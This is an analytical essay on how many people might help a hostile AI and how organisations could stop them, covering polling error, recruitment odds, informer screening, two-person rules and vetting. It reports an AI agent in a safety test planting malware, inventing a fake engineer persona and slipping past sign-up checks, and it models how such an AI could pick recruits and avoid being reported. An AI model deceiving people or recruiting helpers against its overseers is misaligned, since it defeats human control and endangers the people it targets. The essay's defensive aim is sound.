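Surveys are bad at measuring very rare groups, which limits what we could learn by asking people whether they would help a hostile AI. Such a survey would be cheap, though, and researchers already have ways to ask about opinions, intentions and past behaviour separately. The review *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* sorts studies of extremism this way.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 would really help a hostile AI, and that a pollster asks 2,000 people whether they would. About two will say yes and mean it. Suppose also that 3% of respondents are joking or not reading the questions, and that half of these say yes. That adds 30 false yeses. The pollster reports that 1.6% of the public would help a hostile AI, which is 16 times the true figure.

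Errors in the other direction can't make up for this. If both genuine collaborators lied and said no, the survey would lose two people, but it gained 30. When almost everyone's true answer is no, nearly all the mistakes are false yeses. A bigger sample doesn't help either, because the number of careless answers grows with it. The surveys of the need for chaos had the same problem.

Careless answers may explain part of the gap between opinion and action. If some of the 5% who said they approved of suicide bombing had misread the question, fewer than 50,000 people held that view, and a larger share of them acted on it.

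Pollsters can remove some careless respondents by asking questions with only one sensible answer and dropping people who get them wrong. That still leaves sincere people who are mistaken about what they would do. Respondents face no consequences for either answer about a hypothetical AI. Someone who says yes to annoy the pollster may be too afraid to help a real one, and someone who is horrified by the question may feel differently when he is in debt and the offer is real. McCauley says that no polling measure of violent behaviour exists, and that questions about intentions are the nearest substitute.

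A better test would observe what people do. Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An AI laboratory could similarly send its employees an offer that seemed to come from an AI, and count how many replied, ignored it or reported it. This would measure behaviour in the place where it matters most. Staff would find the test unpleasant, and some of those who replied would be curious or would have guessed that it was a test. But we would probably learn more about the pool from a few such trials than from a very large opinion poll.

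### One person in the right place

A hostile AI may not need many willing collaborators. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that losing control of AI would take only "one individual to unleash a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". They mainly mean people who release an AI deliberately, and the claim depends on how capable the agent is and how well others could respond. But the individual would need access to such an agent, so one person with access could matter more than thousands of sympathisers without it.

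If each employee has a probability p of being willing to help a hostile AI, the chance that all 5,000 employees of an organisation are unwilling is (1 − p)^5000, so the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − p)^5000. The table gives this chance for three sizes of organisation.

| Share of people who are willing | 100 people | 5,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
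| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99% | almost 100% |

An organisation of 5,000 can be fairly confident that it has no willing collaborators if the share is one in 100,000, but should assume it has some if the share is one in 1,000. Both shares are within the plausible range. If only 100 of the 5,000 employees can do anything very useful to a hostile AI, the chance that at least one of them is willing is at most 10% (first column of the table). Reducing the number of people with dangerous access from 5,000 to 100 lowers the risk more than making everybody ten times less likely to collaborate, and is probably much easier.

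All this assumes that each employee's willingness is independent of the others', which is unlikely. Colleagues share a culture and sometimes a grievance, and people recruit those they know. Herbig found that among recent spies who were recruited, 40% were recruited by family or friends.

Clustering can greatly change the chance that an organisation contains a collaborator. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is willing on average, but that nine organisations in ten have no willing employees, while one employee in 100 is willing in the rest. A randomly chosen organisation of 5,000 then has only about a 10% chance of containing a collaborator, compared with 99% if employees were independent. But an organisation of that size with any collaborators would have about 50, and they might protect one another.

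The AI would also have to find the willing person. If it asked employees at random, most would refuse, and any of those might report it. If p is the share of employees who are willing and r is the chance that an unwilling person reports the approach, the chance that the AI reaches a willing person before anyone reports it is p / (p + (1 − p)r), assuming there are plenty of people to ask. With one willing person in 1,000 and 1% of the others reporting, this is about 9%. If 10% report, it falls to about 1%.

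These odds are much better for the AI if it can tell who is likely to agree. If it approached people from a group in which one in 20 was willing and 1% of the others would report it, it would succeed 84% of the time. An AI might be able to pick out such people after years of private conversations, and it would not need to search for someone who volunteered. The chance that the AI recruits someone therefore cannot exceed the chance that the organisation contains a willing person, and how far it falls below that depends largely on how well the AI knows the staff.

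### What would make the pool grow or shrink

The share of people willing to betray an employer can change quite quickly. Of the spies Herbig studied, 74 began spying in the 1980s, nearly three times the yearly rate since 1990. The Federation of American Scientists thinks at least as many people held clearances in that decade as in 2010, but the number of clearance holders would have had to be nearly three times as high to explain the difference. Herbig describes an influx of young would-be spies in the armed forces, who often failed.

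A hostile AI could try to enlarge the pool by persuasion. Because the pool is such a small share of the population, a modest change in general opinion might have a large effect on its size. Suppose willingness to help follows a bell curve, and only people above a certain threshold would help. If one person in 1,000 is above it, making everyone more willing by half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out a population is) would put nearly five in 1,000 above it. An equal shift in the other direction would leave about one in 6,000.

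However, people with extreme opinions don't always move with everyone else. McCauley reports online polls of American Muslims from 2016, in which the share who saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam fell from 47% in January to 30% in June. If all their answers reflected a single bell curve of opinion, the share who thought violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified should have fallen from 10% to about 4%. It was 8% in June and 9% in October. Perhaps people with the most extreme views are harder to influence, or perhaps some of the 10% were careless respondents, whose answers wouldn't depend on events. Either way, general persuasion might change the pool less than the bell curve suggests. The experiments on AI persuasion don't resolve this question, since none of them asked anyone to do something harmful.

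Hardship would probably enlarge the pool, but more for some motives than for others. McCauley and Moskalenko say that poverty is not a useful explanation of terrorism, since many terrorists have come from middle-class families. They give more weight to sudden losses, such as a death in the family or the end of a job, which can leave someone cut off and open to new people and ideas. An AI companion might be the first to notice when this happens. Poverty matters more for people who would help for money, because a given sum means more to someone who is short of it. If AI put many people out of work, a hostile AI might be able to hire them for less.

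Whether the AI appeared to be winning could matter more than either. The Nazi party had about 100,000 members in 1929, well under 1% of Germans. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, the party included about 11% of the population at its largest. By then it had ruled the country for years, and membership could help a career. People who wouldn't risk anything for a cause may join it once it looks safe, and others may join for fear of being on the losing side.

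The Dutch figures fit this only partly. Membership of the NSB nearly tripled in the year or so after the Germans arrived. It fell to about 63,000 by the end of 1943, but rose again to around 74,000 in July 1944, when Germany was losing the war. The party began to dissolve after the Allied landings in Normandy. Some members may have thought they had gone too far to leave. A hostile AI's helpers might feel the same, particularly if it kept a record of what they had done.

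McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to what people think the public believes, since this can encourage or discourage political violence. A hostile AI might make helping it look normal by inventing thousands of online supporters. A protective advisor could help by telling its user how few of them were real.

Visible harm should turn many people against a hostile AI. A successionist who had hoped for a wise successor would have to explain why it was killing people, and someone who loved a gentle persona might no longer recognise it. But an attack that killed thousands would also show that the AI was powerful, which could attract people who like destruction or want to be on the winning side. The people with the most doubts would leave first. McCauley and Moskalenko describe the same pattern in radical groups, which lose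 their less committed members when they come into conflict with the state. The pool could become much smaller while those who remained became harder to dissuade.

Governments could make matters worse by treating all sympathisers as suspects. If 99% of them would never act, a crackdown on the whole group would punish 99 harmless people for each one who might act. McCauley and Moskalenko warn that state overreaction can win terrorists new support. People who defend AI rights or grieve for a retired chatbot might come to see the authorities as their enemy, and a hostile AI would reinforce that view.

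McCauley describes a more promising approach that British parole officers have used with people convicted of terrorism offences. The officers found it useful to stop arguing about whether Western governments had harmed Muslims. Instead, they accepted the grievance and asked whether violence reduced Muslim suffering and what might work better. Nobody seems to have properly tested how well this works, but an advisor could try it on a user who thinks AIs deserve to be free. The advisor could leave that belief alone and would only need to convince him that helping this particular AI is a bad way to act on it.

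## What stands in a willing collaborator's way

A collaborator whom no advisor can talk out of helping the AI still has to do something useful for it without getting caught, and nearly everyone around him would want the plan to fail. The AI has to find him, trust him and keep him working, and do the same with anyone else the plan needs.

### Trust between the AI and its helpers

A hostile AI would have trouble telling whether an offer of help was sincere. The sender might be a boaster, a police officer, or a researcher checking whether the AI would accept. A willing collaborator would have a similar problem, because the AI he contacted might be a police trap or an ordinary chatbot playing along with what looks like a story.

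Human conspirators have the same difficulty. In *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (2019), Paul Gill, who studies terrorism at University College London, quotes a warning to extremists about becoming "easy prey for government infiltration". An attacker who works alone avoids the risk that a partner will inform on him, but he also goes without help.

One remedy is to start volunteers on a small illegal task, much as Russia's recruiters did. Suppose 100 people volunteer, of whom 20 are sincere, 70 are boasters and 10 are informers. The table uses invented pass rates to show how many in each group might pass such a test.

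| | Volunteers | Complete the task | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 20 | 16 | 52% |
| Boasters | 70 | 7 | 23% |
| Informers | 10 | 8 | 26% |

The test removes most of the boasters, who never meant to do anything. But the police can let an informer commit a minor offence, or stage one, so informers can pass, and their share rises from 10% to 26%. If the AI picked five helpers at random from those who passed, there would be only about a 20% chance that none of them was an informer.

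A harder test would be more difficult for the police to stage, but it would also put off some sincere volunteers and attract more attention. An AI that had talked privately with someone for years might not need a test, since few police forces would keep up a false identity for that long. People devoted to a persona may therefore be the safest recruits.

An AI also has some advantages over a human ringleader. The police can't arrest it, and it can deal with each helper separately, so that none of them knows about the others. An informer could then expose only his own conversation, but the developer would still learn that its AI was recruiting people, which may be what the AI most needs to hide.

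Sincere helpers can also lose their nerve, confide in a friend, or act too early, as Dylan Earl did. Suppose each helper has a 2% chance per month of giving the plan away. The plan then has a 78% chance of staying secret for a year with one helper, but only a 9% chance with ten.

### The cost of asking

If too few suitable people volunteer, the AI has to approach people itself, and any of them might report it. Suppose each approach independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being reported. At least one report is then more likely than not by the fourteenth approach, and the chance that 50 approaches all go unreported is about 8% (0.95^50).

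This result is weaker if the AI chooses people carefully, because it can then make fewer approaches and avoid those who would go to the police. The table gives the chance that nobody reports anything.

| Chance that an approach leads to a report | 5 approaches | 10 approaches | 50 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |

An AI that knew its candidates well might need to approach only five people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. It would then go unreported 95% of the time, so the risk of asking would hardly be an obstacle.

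The approaches wouldn't be independent, because once one employee reports an offer, the company can warn the others, who are then more likely to report theirs. But a report does nothing if nobody takes it seriously. An employee who gets a strange offer from an AI may assume that it is spam or a colleague's joke, and so may the person he tells. If only one report in ten led to an investigation, and each approach still had the original 5% chance of being reported, there would be a 78% chance that 50 approaches led to no investigation.

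AI laboratories could probably improve these odds with little effort by telling staff where to report such offers and following up on the reports. A protective advisor could also recognise an offer and ask its user whether to report it, which might raise the chance of a report from 5% to 20%. The chance that none of ten approaches is reported would then fall from 60% to 11%. Advisors may therefore do more to stop willing collaborators by prompting people who turn a hostile AI down to report it than by advising the collaborators themselves.

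### What the people around an attacker know

Friends and relatives may also find out what a collaborator is doing. The best evidence comes from research on terrorists who attack alone, who might seem the hardest to notice in advance.

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned such attacks. In 79% of cases, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family and friends knew the person intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58%, somebody knew specific details of the preparations.

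Later figures vary, partly because researchers count different things. In Gill's 2019 presentation, others knew of the attacker's grievances, ideology and desire to hurt people in 86.5% of cases. In a 2016 RUSI paper from a European project on lone attackers, 46% of attackers had revealed extreme views or an intention to act, sometimes unwittingly. Religiously inspired attackers made 45% of these disclosures to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. Multiplying each share by the 46% suggests that friends or family had some warning of roughly one religiously inspired attacker in five and one right-wing attacker in twelve.

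Despite these differences, Gill's research review *Lone-actor terrorism* concludes that somebody generally knew something beforehand and that attacks are rarely impulsive. *Scattered Attacks* likewise describes a recurrent finding that most lone attackers are "not that alone", since many have personal ties to radical networks.

These figures may overstate how often other people know about a plot. Gill, Horgan and Deckert relied on public sources and included planned attacks that never took place. A plotter who told his friends was probably more likely to get caught before he could act, and so to end up in the data, than one who told nobody and then gave up.

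Knowing about a plan also does not guarantee stopping it. According to Gill's presentation, no further action followed in 37.8% of cases. In 17.6%, somebody reported the plotter and the police arrested him in time, and another 2.7% led to a sting operation. Even a report may not be enough. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a research review, notes that the teenager who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, had already been referred to government prevention programmes three times.

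Most alarming talk leads nowhere, which makes it harder to blame the people who did nothing. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 people recruited through a website for research participants. Of these, 22.6% knew of somebody else's extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The sample wasn't representative, but if the 7.8% figure held in a country with 50 million adults, 3.9 million of them would have witnessed such a threat. If a tenth of those witnesses went to the police, the police would receive 390,000 reports.

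A willing collaborator might also give his family less to notice than a terrorist does. A terrorist may like to talk about his cause, but someone renting out his identity for money has good reason to keep quiet. His work may also look harmless to others, as James's project did to his friends.

A willing collaborator could also confide in the AI. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) argues that people can now act on their own while extremist networks online influence and support them. Someone who gets encouragement from strangers has less need to tell his family what he is planning. A hostile AI could provide the same encouragement, and unlike an online forum, it would have no other members who might become alarmed and call the police.

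### Protecting the people around a collaborator

Most of these people would want their advisors to work, even if the collaborator doesn't want his to. In one recent case, an ordinary chatbot helped a bystander resist an AI agent's deception.

In July 2026, an agent in AISI's hacking test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a stranger helped the maintainer who refused it. The stranger was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade journal. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects that would improve his résumé. He noticed that an update to a network-scanning program contained hidden malware and posted a warning.

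The agent replied that the update was harmless. It then created a second account for an invented German engineer called Lena Brandt and used it to support its claim. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which confirmed his suspicions, and he stood by his warning. The program's creator rejected the update. Demir had assumed the agent was human because it lied to him.

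A second opinion was very valuable here, because the agent had made Demir look outnumbered. But he had to think to ask for one. A protective advisor that was already running could have offered one to both him and the maintainer.

Anthropic also makes Mythos 5, the model behind the agent. Nothing suggests that this affected the answer Demir got, but if both systems had shared a hidden goal, Claude might have told him that the code was fine. People would be safer if their advisor and the AI they are worried about came from different developers, though they won't always know who made that AI.

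One success doesn't show that people will usually win. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The agent also sent messages and files meant to make people's AI coding tools run malicious code. An advisor that can act on its user's computer could be vulnerable to the same trick.

The agent's behaviour also recurred in replays and simulations of the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from a particular point in the test, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test for AISI and found that the model often reasoned, without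 good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

A willing collaborator would have made the deception much more convincing. Lena Brandt had no history, but a real engineer with ten years of honest contributions could have vouched for the code under his own name. He would still have had to deceive the maintainer, whom an advisor could help protect. In the simple model of protection above, an advisor protects an ordinary target 58% of the time. If a collaborator had to deceive three colleagues whose advisors worked independently, all three deceptions would succeed at most 7% of the time (0.42³). The advisors would help much less if he only needed a colleague to do something that looked routine.

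Advisors could also help families act on what they know. Suppose the technician's sister learns that he is spending his savings on computers for an AI that has told him to keep quiet. She doesn't want to call the police on her brother over what may be a harmless obsession. Her advisor can't read his messages, but it can tell her what has happened in similar cases, how to raise the subject without making him defensive, and whom to call if he seems to be putting people in danger. Many people who knew about an attack in advance might have done something if they had seen an option besides reporting the attacker.

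### Requiring a second person

Many organisations already plan for one of their own employees turning against them. A common precaution is to require two people for any especially dangerous act. For example, two officers must act together to launch American nuclear missiles. Banks separate the people who make trades from the people who record them.

Some of the best evidence for such rules comes from cases where they were missing. Nick Leeson ran both trading and record-keeping at the Singapore office of Barings, a British bank, and used this to hide losses of more than £800 million. The bank collapsed in 1995.

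The crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 in March 2015 is a more direct example. The co-pilot, who apparently needed to be alone, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators soon recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed this the following year and let airlines weigh the risks themselves. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, and that nobody had told the airline.

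How well a second person guards against a willing collaborator depends on who chooses that person. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a hostile AI. If the organisation assigns each collaborator a partner at random, there is only a 0.1% chance that the partner is also willing. But if the collaborator can choose from 99 colleagues, there is a 9% chance that at least one is willing. The chance is higher if he works among friends who share his views. Random assignment is therefore much safer, although less convenient.

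The rule also loses most of its value if the second person approves nine requests in ten without reading them. An advisor on his work account could help by pointing out unusual requests.

A patient attacker can try to become the second person himself. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in recent versions of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan had made useful contributions to the project for about two years, until its overworked maintainer trusted him to release new versions. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the maintainer to share control. Freund investigated only because logging in was taking about half a second longer than it should have. A hostile AI could use the same approach, but it would not need the two years if a willing collaborator already held such a position.

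### Vetting staff and checking customers

Employers can also try to keep potential collaborators out of sensitive jobs by vetting people, usually for things like debts, criminal records and undisclosed foreign contacts. It is hard to measure how well this works, because nobody knows how many of the people who were rejected would have done any harm. The low rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances is encouraging, but there is no similar group of unvetted people to compare them with.

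Vetting misses some people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed two lie-detector tests before his arrest in 1994. By then he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Continued checks on employees, particularly their finances, might have caught him earlier. Such checks would be less useful against someone who helped an AI out of devotion, since he might have no unexplained income or foreign friends. Asking applicants what they think of AI would mostly flag people with harmless opinions.

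Suppliers can check their customers too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud-computing companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such checks should hinder an AI acting alone, but only if suppliers carry them out properly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent in the AISI test got past GitHub's sign-up checks by disguising where its traffic came from. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tried to buy anonymous shell companies for their study *Global Shell Games*, about half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification.

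Even a perfect identity check would not stop a willing collaborator, because he is who he says he is. His real name and clean record are a large part of what he offers the AI. To stop him, a supplier would have to notice something odd about the order, such as a private customer suddenly wanting hundreds of servers.

Companies that make DNA to order often check both the customer and the order, since some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. A collaborator at a real laboratory would pass the customer check honestly, so the order check matters more. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested it by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. More encouragingly, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that screening software missed many AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins at first, but caught about 97% of those most likely to work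 after its makers updated it.

These barriers can be useful without being perfect. If a supplier limits how many servers each customer can rent without explaining why they need them, the AI needs more people to rent them. If an act requires two people, the AI has to recruit or deceive both. It has to approach each additional person and then rely on them to keep quiet, so a plan that would probably succeed with one helper becomes very risky with ten.

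### One helper, or none

A plan that needs only one person therefore avoids most of the obstacles. An AI that has known a particular engineer for years may need to make only one approach. If he can do everything from his own desk in a month, with the same 2% monthly chance of giving the plan away, he has a 98% chance of staying undetected. He has no partner who could inform on him and no colleague to deceive, so other people's advisors might never see any sign of the plan.

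Such a person may well exist in a large organisation even if willing collaborators are rare. The best protection is probably to make sure no job gives one person that much power. Having to involve a second person might also deter someone who is only half willing. Some organisations will find this too slow or expensive, especially if their competitors don't do it.

A different worry is that a hostile AI might eventually need no human allies. Robots that could install and repair computers would remove one of its main reasons for needing them, and it could invent people to fill some of the other roles. The agent in the AISI test invented a colleague, Lena Brandt, to vouch for its code. She wasn't convincing enough, but a later persona might have a long work history and appear on video calls.

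Suppose a company has 100 employees with dangerous access and replaces 95 of them with AI systems. If one person in 1,000 is willing to help a hostile AI, the chance that at least one employee with this access is willing falls from about 10% to 0.5%. But each of the remaining five probably controls more than before, and the systems doing the other 95 jobs might be hostile. Whether the company is safer depends on whether it can trust those systems more than the people they replaced.

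Work that no longer needs human labour can still require human approval. A data centre that robots could run by themselves might still need two people, physically present, to approve a large expansion. Companies will be tempted to drop such steps because they cause delays and nearly always end in approval. Each step they drop reduces the number of people a hostile AI would have to recruit or deceive.
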